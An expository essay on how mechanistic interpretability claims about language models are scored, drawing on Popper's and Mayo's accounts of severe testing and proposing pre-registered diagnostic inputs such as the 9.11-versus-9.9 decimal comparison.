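# Designated diagnostic cases as severe tests of mechanistic claims about model behaviour

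## Mechanistic claims and how they are usually scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Developers design the training process that adjusts the network's parameters, but they do not write the resulting computation by hand, so researchers have to reconstruct how the network produces the behaviour they observe. This reconstruction leads to a mechanistic claim, which is a statement that a model produces a behaviour by a particular internal process that particular components carry out. Researchers usually support such a claim with an aggregate score, a measure of fit averaged or correlated over many inputs.

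A designated diagnostic case is a different kind of evidence, consisting of one input and the model's observed output. Researchers choose it before testing a claim because the claim and its rivals predict different things about it. Whether researchers need such cases depends on what the ordinary scores can detect, which is hard to judge without some idea of how a language model works.

### From tokens to logits

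A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards and widely studied by interpretability researchers, computes logits in 12 layers. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total at the last position into logits.

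Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a transformed version of the information at the positions with high weights. A head "attends" to a token when it puts a high weight on it. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all, and researchers label them by layer and number, as in "head 9.9". Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which sit between the attention layers, are blocks of neurons that process each position separately.

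A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that no satisfying formal definition exists. Single neurons make poor features because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers therefore train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary.

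### The indirect object identification circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and a simple rule solves it: choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the model does it. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

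They worked backwards from the logits. First they looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage they replaced one head's output, along one route only, with what that head would have produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and they measured how far the margin between "Mary" and "John" fell. The search ended in a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections said to carry out the task. It contains 26 heads. Its main line runs as follows:

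1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. A pair of induction heads supplies the same information by a more roundabout route.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Their output changes what the next group of heads looks for, so that those heads attend less to "John". The position of the first "John" matters more here than the name itself.
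3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the name that remains and copy it into the output, which raises the logit for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues checked the heads' roles as well as the wiring. When they simulated a name-mover head attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two findings complicated the account. Some heads push against the correct answer, and disabling all the name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying.

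### Three strengths of claim

Mechanistic claims can be about importance ("Head 9.9 matters for this task"), role ("Head 9.9 is a name mover") or the algorithm ("The model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one"). Papers often make all three within a paragraph, but they need different evidence. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, discusses this at length.

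To support an importance claim, researchers need only disable the head and see whether the output changes. A role claim also requires that the head's weights have a structure that fits the role, that the head not do something else on other inputs, and that the label yield predictions researchers can test separately. For an algorithm claim, the evidence must also favour the proposed algorithm over other procedures that would give the same answers on the same sentences. For indirect object identification, the guide rates the evidence as strong for the components and moderate for the algorithm, since nobody has shown that detect, suppress and copy is the only procedure compatible with the results.

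A label like "name mover" already attributes a role to a component, so a finding that the component is important can turn into a claim about an algorithm within a few sentences and with no new experiment. Sharkey and colleagues similarly complain that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Most scores for circuits leave such claims untested, because they measure whether a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, not what each component does.

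### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with a neutral or substitute value and seeing what changes. To test a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. In both cases, they have to choose which replacement values to use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. This is the simplest option, but it is crude because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the activation's usual average as if it were a constant. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three different names. This average keeps the grammar and the information that a name should come next, but removes which name it is and whether any name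 is repeated. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, often the same prompt with the crucial words changed, so that the component takes a value the model actually produces.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a further variant, which replaces a component's output with a constant trained to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. They argue that ablation deletes the information a component carried, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing makes the model process the input as if it were a different one, or puts it in a muddled state that never arose in training. On indirect object identification, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation,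 so most of the damage measured by the older methods came from the substitute value.

The choice of ablation method also affects what the circuit must include. If researchers use zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever leads the model to predict a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

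### The usual scores

The most common score for a circuit is the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. With everything outside the indirect object circuit mean-ablated, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, which gives the published figure of 87%.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a more general version, normalised faithfulness:

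$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the quantity of interest, usually a logit difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of *f* = 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and *f* = 1 means it matches the full model on *m*. The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits of many sizes and reports either the area under the resulting curve or the area between the curve and 1.

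These scores vary with both the measurement procedure and the prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-scored the indirect object circuit under several reasonable procedures, which differed in whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, inserted means or resampled values, and treated token positions separately. Depending on the procedure, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. Even with the procedure fixed, the circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

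Wang and colleagues had found a related weakness themselves. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both about equally. This held for random sets of heads, but when they searched deliberately for sets that would break the match, they found some that left the two up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original margin.

Another score compares the full range of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities $P_N$ and the circuit's $P_C$ is

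$$D = \sum_t P_N(t)\,\log\frac{P_N(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

summed over every possible next token *t*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It picks up changes that a logit difference ignores, such as a circuit that still prefers "Mary" to "John" but now ranks "the" above both. It remains an average, however. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes this explicit by defining faithfulness as the expected value, over the task's inputs, of whichever measure of similarity the researcher has picked.

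For sparse autoencoders the standard score is loss recovered. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. As *SAEBench* (2025) sets it out, the score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. This is the faithfulness formula again, with zero ablation as the baseline.

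That baseline is a problem. The formula can be rearranged as

$$1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

so the score is 1 minus the damage done by the reconstruction, divided by the damage done by the baseline. The worse the baseline, the smaller that fraction, whatever the quality of the reconstruction. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5. Against a baseline loss of 3.0 the score is 50%. Against a baseline of 12.0 it is 95%, for exactly the same reconstruction. Setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks a model, so real baselines resemble the second case. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give a striking instance from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their largest autoencoder scored 98.2% by this measure, yet inserting it left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth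 of the computing power. The score nevertheless remains in use, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026).

A better baseline would not show whether the dictionary contains the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, some far more frequent than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. For example, their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for those of the fully trained autoencoders.

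The last common score applies to verbal explanations of single neurons or features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short description of what makes a neuron active. A language model then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between guesses $c_i$ and true activations $a_i$ over *n* tokens:

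$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

with μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. Descriptions that are too broad can do well on it. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score. Part of the fault lies in the choice of text. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures by corrupting the labels that a correct description would give, for instance by deleting half of them, and seeing whether the score fell. Plain correlation passed. Correlation over a sample weighted towards the neuron's strongest activations, the version Bills and colleagues used, did not.

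Aggregate scores are still useful, because a circuit that recovers little of a model's behaviour under a sensible ablation is missing something. But ordinary inputs dominate an average. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in only 0.7% of the standard sentences, so a circuit could differ from the model on all of those and still agree with it 99.3% of the time. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the published circuit, which had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

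Sharkey and colleagues list predicting unusual failures as one of several options for validating an explanation, and researchers can publish a circuit without attempting it. Should a mechanistic claim also have to predict specific anomalies, named in advance, that a false account would probably get wrong?

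## What makes a test severe

In philosophy of science, a severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who distrusted theories that seemed to explain everything. Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings and attributed his confidence to his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

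Popper objected that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. On this theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime. A man who gives his life trying to save the child also feels inferior, and needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Since neither act could have counted against the theory, neither supports it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced away from it, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. If the 1919 photographs had shown no displacement, they would have refuted the theory, and almost everyone before Einstein would have expected none.

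Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one where people who did not already hold the theory would have expected a result that contradicted it. He also thought researchers must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory, and he doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so.

### Popper's measure

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, the book that contains this lecture, turned the idea into a formula. Let *h* be the hypothesis, *e* the evidence and *b* the background knowledge that nobody is questioning for the moment. The severity of *e* as a test of *h* is

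$$S'(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e, hb)}{p(e, b)}$$

where *p(e, hb)* is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and the background together, and *p(e, b)* is its probability given the background alone. Popper also gave a version that cannot go above 1:

$$S(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e, hb) - p(e, b)}{p(e, hb) + p(e, b)}$$

Both versions rank tests in the same order. His example was a position of Mars predicted from Newton's theory and the planet's past positions. The less probable that position is without Newton's theory, the more severe the test.

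The indirect object task shows how much difference this can make. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of the standard sentences. Suppose a mechanistic claim implies which name the model will prefer on one sentence, and the researcher's only background knowledge is this success rate. If the claim predicts the right name and the model prefers it, *S′* is 1/0.993, or about 1.007, and *S* is 0.004. If the claim predicts the wrong name and the model prefers that, *S′* is 1/0.007, or about 143, and *S* is 0.99. If the background knowledge already includes the result, *p(e, b)* is 1 and the test has no severity. This bears on a separate dispute about whether known data can test a claim.

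Popper saw no way to put numbers on these probabilities outside games of chance and statistics. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) raises a further difficulty. If universal laws have a logical probability of zero on any evidence, as Popper held, then his closely related measure of how well a theory has stood up to testing cannot be applied to them. By contrast, Poletiek (2009) argues in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing* that the severity measure solves several problems of Popper's purely logical account of falsification. The severity measure's main limitation for judging mechanistic claims is that it does not account for how the researcher arrived at *h* or chose *e*. Two researchers with the same hypothesis and the same evidence get the same score, even if one tried fifty other hypotheses first.

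### Mayo's error-statistical account

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, has developed the most detailed modern theory of severity. She calls her approach error statistics because it judges evidence by how often the method that produced it would lead to error. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, starts from the minimal principle that researchers do not have evidence for a claim if they have done little or nothing that would have found it flawed. This principle, the weak severity requirement, rules out bad evidence but does not define good evidence. Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, calls cases that fail this requirement BENT, for "bad evidence, no test".

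A high interpretability score for a sparse autoencoder is poor evidence that training has found the model's real features, because partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

The strong requirement adds that when a test highly capable of finding flaws in a claim finds few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. Popper would not have gone this far, since he held that theories can survive criticism but that nothing can positively justify them. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, argues that this position kept Popper's followers from making progress. They insisted that only severe tests support a theory, but could not show why anyone should accept that principle.

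Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, states the formal version as two conditions. For data to support a hypothesis *H*:

- (S-1) *H* must agree with the data; and
- (S-2) with high probability, *H* would not have passed the test so well if *H* were false.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, write the severity with which a claim *C* passes a test *T* with result *x* as SEV(*T*, *x*, *C*). The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book of that name, puts the second condition into a single expression. In Mayo and Spanos's notation it becomes

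$$\mathrm{SEV}(T, x, C) = P\big(d(X, C) > d(x, C);\ C \text{ is false}\big)$$

Here *d* measures how badly a result fits the claim, *x* is the result the researchers got, and *X* stands for the results they could have got from the same test. Severity is therefore the probability of a worse fit than the one observed, assuming the claim is false.

The expression uses the probability of "a worse fit" rather than of the exact result because any result described in enough detail is improbable on every hypothesis, including the true one. Severity differs from the power of a test, which is the probability that the test will reject a false hypothesis. Researchers can calculate power before they collect data, using a fixed cut-off for rejection, but severity depends on the result they obtain.

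### Testing a mean

Mayo's standard example concerns a water plant with a leak in its cooling system. The water the plant discharges should average no more than about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency for the wildlife. Engineers take 100 measurements. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The engineers' average is 152 degrees.

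Consider the claim that the true mean μ is above 151. An average of 152 agrees with it. If the claim is false, μ is 151 or lower, and a worse fit would be an average below 152. The calculation uses μ = 151 because this is the hardest false value to detect; anything lower would make an average below 152 more probable still. With *Z* for a standard normal variable,

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > 151) = P(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 151) = P(Z \le 1) = 0.84$$

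For the stronger claim that μ is above 153, the same data give

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > 153) = P(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 153) = P(Z \le -1) = 0.16$$

If the true mean were exactly 153, the engineers would get an average higher than 152 about 84% of the time. Inferring "above 153" from a result like theirs would therefore be wrong in most such cases. This makes the measurements poor evidence for the second claim, though they are decent evidence for the first.

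A test's severity is therefore defined only relative to the claim it is supposed to support. The number also changes with the test and the result, as the table shows.

| Claim | Measurements | Observed average | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ > 151 | 100 | 152 | 0.84 |
| μ > 153 | 100 | 152 | 0.16 |
| μ > 151 | 25 | 152 | 0.69 |
| μ > 151 | 100 | 153 | 0.98 |

Ablating everything outside the indirect object identification circuit might be a fairly severe test of the claim that its attention heads are enough to produce the right name. It is a much weaker test of the claim that those heads carry out the proposed algorithm, because the circuit would also have passed if they carried out a different procedure that produced the same name.

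The calculation behind 0.84 holds the water's temperature fixed at 151 degrees and works out how the average would vary. It assigns no probability to any temperature, so 0.84 is not the probability that the water is above 151 degrees. In this example, a Bayesian who began by treating all temperatures as equally likely would also get 0.84 for that probability. *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, argues that reading test results this way distorts what they are for, even where the numbers agree.

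A claim can be highly probable without being, in Mayo's phrase, highly well probed. If the thermometer has jammed at 152, the water may well be above 151, and the engineers may have excellent reasons for thinking so. But the reading would have been 152 whatever the temperature, so the probability of a worse fit is zero and the claim has passed no test.

High severity in one test also does not guarantee that a researcher will settle on the truth as data accumulate. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge unless the threshold for accepting a claim changes with the sample size. If the true mean were exactly 151, for instance, a researcher who accepted "above 151" whenever its severity reached 0.95 would be wrong 5% of the time, however large each study's sample.

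### Selection effects

Suppose the plant has twenty outlets, all discharging water at exactly 150 degrees. An engineer takes 100 measurements at each, finds that the hottest outlet averages 152, and reports only that one. The reported data are the same as before. With a single outlet at 150 degrees, the chance of an average below 152 is 0.977, which is the severity of the claim that the water is above 150. With twenty outlets, the chance that all of them average below 152 is 0.977 to the twentieth power, or about 0.63. The engineer had a 37% chance of a false alarm at one or more outlets, so the claim about the hottest outlet has passed a much weaker test.

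Mayo calls these biasing selection effects. They arise when researchers choose their data, their hypothesis or their standard of success in a way that violates the severity requirement or makes it impossible to assess. Her main example is a clinical trial that finds no benefit from a treatment. The researchers then search the results by age, sex, education and medical history, and try different measures of benefit, until some group of treated patients looks better off. She compares this to the Texas marksman who shoots at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes, so that the holes fit the target very well however badly he shot.

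Interpretability researchers can easily get a favourable result even when their claim is false. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matters for some task, and that each has a 2.3% chance of passing a test of importance through noise alone. If the heads' results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. Researchers can also choose among scoring procedures that give the same circuit very different scores. If a researcher tries several and publishes the best result, readers cannot tell from the score how easy it was to get.

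Researchers can correct for some of this. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so that twenty tests at an overall rate of 5% must each meet a standard of 0.25%. Researchers can also fix the analysis in advance, which removes the choice. Not all searching does harm, however. Mayo mentions DNA matching, where investigators search for the source of a sample. Chance matches are rare, and every profile that fails to match rules somebody out, so a long search can make the final match more convincing. A search does harm when it would probably have turned up something equally impressive even if the claim were false. Researchers can check this for a circuit search by running the same search where there is no such mechanism to find, for example on a network with random weights.

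### Base rates

A common objection is that severity does not account for base rates, meaning how often claims of a given kind are true. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 mechanisms, of which ten are correct. They use a test that every correct mechanism passes and 95% of incorrect ones fail. The ten correct mechanisms pass, along with about 50 of the 990 incorrect ones. Each of these 60 or so has passed a test with a severity of 0.95, but only about one in six is correct.

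The arithmetic is right, but error statisticians reply that it answers a different question. They are willing to use the frequency with which a quantity varies from case to case when that frequency is known. Such frequencies are rarely available for scientific hypotheses, which, as Mayo notes, is why the statistician Jerzy Neyman developed methods that do not depend on them. Someone deciding how far to trust a published circuit might reasonably want both numbers. But there is no tally of how many proposed mechanisms turn out to be correct, and even a good tally would not measure what a particular experiment was able to detect.

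Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, make a related criticism using Mayo's example. Suppose the water is normally at 100 degrees, not 150, and the engineers again measure 152. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16, although something has obviously gone wrong and the plant needs to act. They conclude that Mayo's measure neglects context.

Mayo replies that the analysis still takes the normal temperature into account. An average 50 standard errors above it would be overwhelming evidence that the water is hotter than normal, or would lead the engineers to suspect the thermometer, but it would not be good evidence that the mean is above 153. Her reply seems right about the evidence. The plant should act because the water is very probably above 150 and the emergency level is close, and neither reason depends on believing that the mean is above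 153.

### Bayes factors

Van Dongen and colleagues also argue that Bayesian statistics can do the work of severity. Bayesians compare two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one divided by their probability under the other:

$$BF_{10}(x) = \frac{p(x \mid H_1)}{p(x \mid H_0)}$$

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the odds someone gave *H*₁ over *H*₀ before seeing the data gives the odds they should hold afterwards. By a widely used convention, a factor above 10 is strong evidence for *H*₁. The calculation uses only the observed data. This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that the probabilities of those data under the competing hypotheses contain all the evidence.

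The two schools therefore disagree about a researcher who keeps collecting data until the average is two standard errors from zero and then stops. With enough data, the average is certain to get that far at some point even if the true value is zero. An error statistician considers the result worthless as evidence of an effect, while a Bayesian interprets it exactly as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start.

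Van Dongen and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A severe test sets two hypotheses against each other that each rule out many outcomes and that make clearly different predictions. They measure the value of a planned test by the strength of evidence it can be expected to produce in either direction:

$$E\big[\,|\log BF_{10}|\,\big] = \int p(y)\,|\log BF_{10}(y)|\,dy$$

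where *y* ranges over the possible results.

Their example is an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. Under a vague hypothesis, one treatment's success rate is anywhere below 50% and the other's is anywhere above it. Under a specific hypothesis, the rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any rates. When the results match the predictions, the specific hypothesis gets more support from four patients per treatment (a Bayes factor of 4.37) than the vague one gets from twenty (3.89). With twenty patients per treatment, the expected strength of evidence is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster when it is wrong, which is Popper's point about risk in Bayesian terms.

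They add a form of error control. Before an experiment, a Bayesian can calculate how often it would produce misleading evidence. In one of their examples, comparing two groups of 36 people would wrongly favour "no effect" 9.6% of the time when a moderate effect exists, and would be inconclusive 55% of the time. They therefore do not count the test as severe. On their reconstruction, there is evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor is high enough and misleading evidence would be improbable if the claim's competitor were true.

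Mayo's 2025 paper is a reply to this proposal. She argues that its two conditions conflict. If the likelihood principle is correct, the Bayes factor contains all the evidence once the data are in, and the chance that the experiment would have misled is irrelevant. Bayesians can prove that misleading results are rare when both hypotheses are fully specified and named in advance. In that case, if *H*₀ is true, the probability of a Bayes factor above *c* in favour of *H*₁ is at most 1/*c*, so a factor above 20 will turn up no more than 5% of the time. But a researcher who looks at the data first can always construct a hypothesis that fits them better than the true one does.

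A Bayesian might answer that such a hypothesis deserves a low prior probability. Mayo thinks the fault lies in what the test could detect, not in how believable the hypothesis is. In her 2024 lecture she points out that hypotheses found by trawling through data are often seductive because they are believable. She is content for Bayesians to keep using Bayes factors, but asks them to also report how severely each claim has been tested.

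Bayesians can handle some kinds of selection better than others. If the engineer with twenty outlets publishes all twenty averages, a Bayesian analysis can use them all, and the hottest one will look much less remarkable. Selection is harder to correct for when readers see only the result that the researcher selected. Readers of interpretability papers are usually in this position, because they see the final circuit but seldom every prompt set, ablation and threshold that the researchers tried. Mayo's demand for an account of the search is useful to these readers whichever theory of probability is right.

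### Too many alternatives

The hardest objection for mechanistic claims is that "if *H* were false" covers countless alternatives, each of which may give a different probability of passing the test. Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan rules out the alternative that all swans are black, but it takes a large sample to distinguish the claim from the alternative that fewer than 80% are white. They conclude that severity must always be relative to a particular competitor.

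Mayo draws the opposite lesson from the same swan example. Seeing a white swan is impossible if all swans are black, so the Bayes factor for "90% are white" over "all are black" is infinite. But the sighting does not rule out 30% or 60%. A claim can be decisively favoured over one alternative and remain almost untested, and Mayo calls it a fallacy to count such a result as good evidence for the claim. In her account, the alternatives must together cover every way the claim could be false within a statistical model. They do in the water plant example, because every temperature is either above 151 or not, and the engineers can calculate the worst case.

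For larger theories, where no model lists the alternatives, Mayo proposes testing one possible error at a time. In her eclipse example, astronomers could ask whether starlight was deflected by more than the 0.87 arcseconds that Newtonian physics allowed. It seemed to be, but they still had to ask whether the sun's gravity was the cause, and they tested other explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. Several of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction, but each failed a test of its own. A precise estimate came only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars. At each stage, she says, the evidence severely supported only limited parts of the theory. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, examines whether an approach that demands low error probabilities can handle high-level theories at all.

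For most claims about a model's algorithm, as in the eclipse example and unlike the water plant, SEV has no exact value. Nobody has a list of every procedure a network the size of GPT-2 small could use to choose between "Mary" and "John", let alone the probability that each would produce a given faithfulness score. Researchers can still describe a specific rival mechanism, work out what it would make the model do on a particular input, and check whether the model does that or what the original claim predicts. A claim that passes has been tested only against that rival, not against mechanisms nobody has thought of.

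## What a designated diagnostic case is

A mechanistic claim and its rival can predict different outputs when a model compares decimals. *Number Cookbook*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, shows OpenAI's GPT-4o answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Suppose a model makes this mistake but gets most pairs of decimals right, and a researcher who has studied it on ordinary pairs claims that it compares numbers by value (claim V). A rival account, R, is that the model compares the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers, so it ranks 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is more than 9. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an explanation close to R, in which the model splits the numbers into tokens and compares the last ones, "11" and "9". V and R both predict that the model will choose 9.8 over 9.3, but only R predicts that it will choose 9.11 over 9.9.

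This pair and the model's answer to it make a designated diagnostic case for V if they meet five conditions:

1. The model gives the same output when researchers repeat the input under stated settings.
2. Researchers have named at least one rival that predicts a different output.
3. The claim implies a particular output, such as "9.9", and not just a direction, such as "more errors on longer decimals".
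4. Researchers choose the case before they test the claim on it.
5. They agree beforehand that a wrong prediction will count against the claim.

No single work sets out all five, so the definition is a reconstruction from several literatures. The demand for risky predictions comes from philosophy of science, and the call for researchers to commit to a failure condition comes from recent guidance on interpretability. Political scientists have the most to say about rival explanations and the choice of cases.

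### What the conditions require

To be reproducible, a designated case has to specify the model, the wording and the format. Sandoval (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, judged 9.11 larger than 9.8 in a chat or question-and-answer format but answered correctly in a simpler one. The answer also varies between models. In *Which number is larger*, a comparison by the software company Opper, Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11 over 9.9, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 chose 9.9. If a model picks its words partly at random, the case also has to specify how often the output should appear.

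Researchers need to name a rival mechanism because different mechanisms can produce the same observation (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*). In *Case Studies*, a guide for researchers on war and peace, Levy (2008) advises them to look for cases where the alternative explanations contradict their own.

A claim that a component matters for a task does not imply a particular output, and Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies claim nothing more specific. Even V predicts an answer only if it includes the claim that the model's answer follows from its internal comparison of the numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a simple classifier could read from a model's activations which of two numbers was larger, but when the numbers were in different notations, the models'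 own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. A model might therefore compare numbers by value internally and still answer wrongly.

Gerring (2012), in *Social Science Methodology*, prefers specific, risky predictions to the usual social science prediction that more of one thing leads to more of another. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports an anomaly that would allow a specific prediction. On a counting task, 32 of the 47 wrong answers that Google's gemini-3.7-flash gave in plain digits were exactly 100 too low. The claim that the model loses track of long sequences predicts errors of some kind, whereas an account of how it drops a hundred would predict an answer of 197 when the true count is 297.

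Choosing the case before the test stops researchers from trying many inputs and reporting only those that suit the claim. This does not settle whether they may already know the model's output on the case when they choose it.

*Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) gives an example of a dispute in which nobody has agreed what would count as a theory's failure. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to bring about the Spanish–American War of 1898 so that they could seize the Philippines. Critics reply that the leaders' diaries, letters and official archives don't mention a conspiracy. The theory's defenders answer that good conspirators leave no records. Both sides accept the evidence but disagree about what the theory predicted.

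Someone defending V could do the same by blaming any wrong answer on a fault like the one described in *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*. This blog post about Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT concludes that the model represents the right comparison internally but that its last MLP biases the answer towards "Yes". Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, part of an online set of standards for circuit claims, limits this kind of defence by asking researchers to state a disconfirming result, with a threshold, before they collect the data. It rejects the condition "The circuit is real unless ablation fails", because researchers can always put the missing component back into the circuit.

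### Other kinds of test input

Researchers already use several kinds of input that resemble designated cases. One is the held-out test item, which they set aside while building an explanation so that they can test the explanation on new data. Mechanistic Validity gives an example that uses 200 held-out prompts to test whether one MLP in GPT-2 small is central to subject-verb agreement. The example has a threshold for failure, but its prompts were not selected to produce different answers under a rival mechanism.

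A benchmark measures how well a model performs a task. Yang and colleagues designed one for number skills, with questions such as "What is the sixth digit of 19494433?" Many different mechanisms could produce the same score.

An adversarial example is an input built or altered to make a model fail. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes how adding irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems cut some models' performance by up to 65%. The drop shows that these models are fragile, but it is evidence about a mechanistic claim only if the claim and a rival predict different answers to the altered problems.

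A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, so researchers can see whether that difference affects the output. "9.2 or 9.1?" and "9.2 or 9.3?" differ by one digit, but this pair cannot separate V from R because both predict that the model's choice will change from 9.2 to 9.3. V and R make different predictions for "9.9 or 9.11?" and "9.90 or 9.11?", which differ only by a zero. R predicts that the model will choose 9.11 over 9.9 but 9.90 over 9.11, while V predicts that the zero will make no difference.

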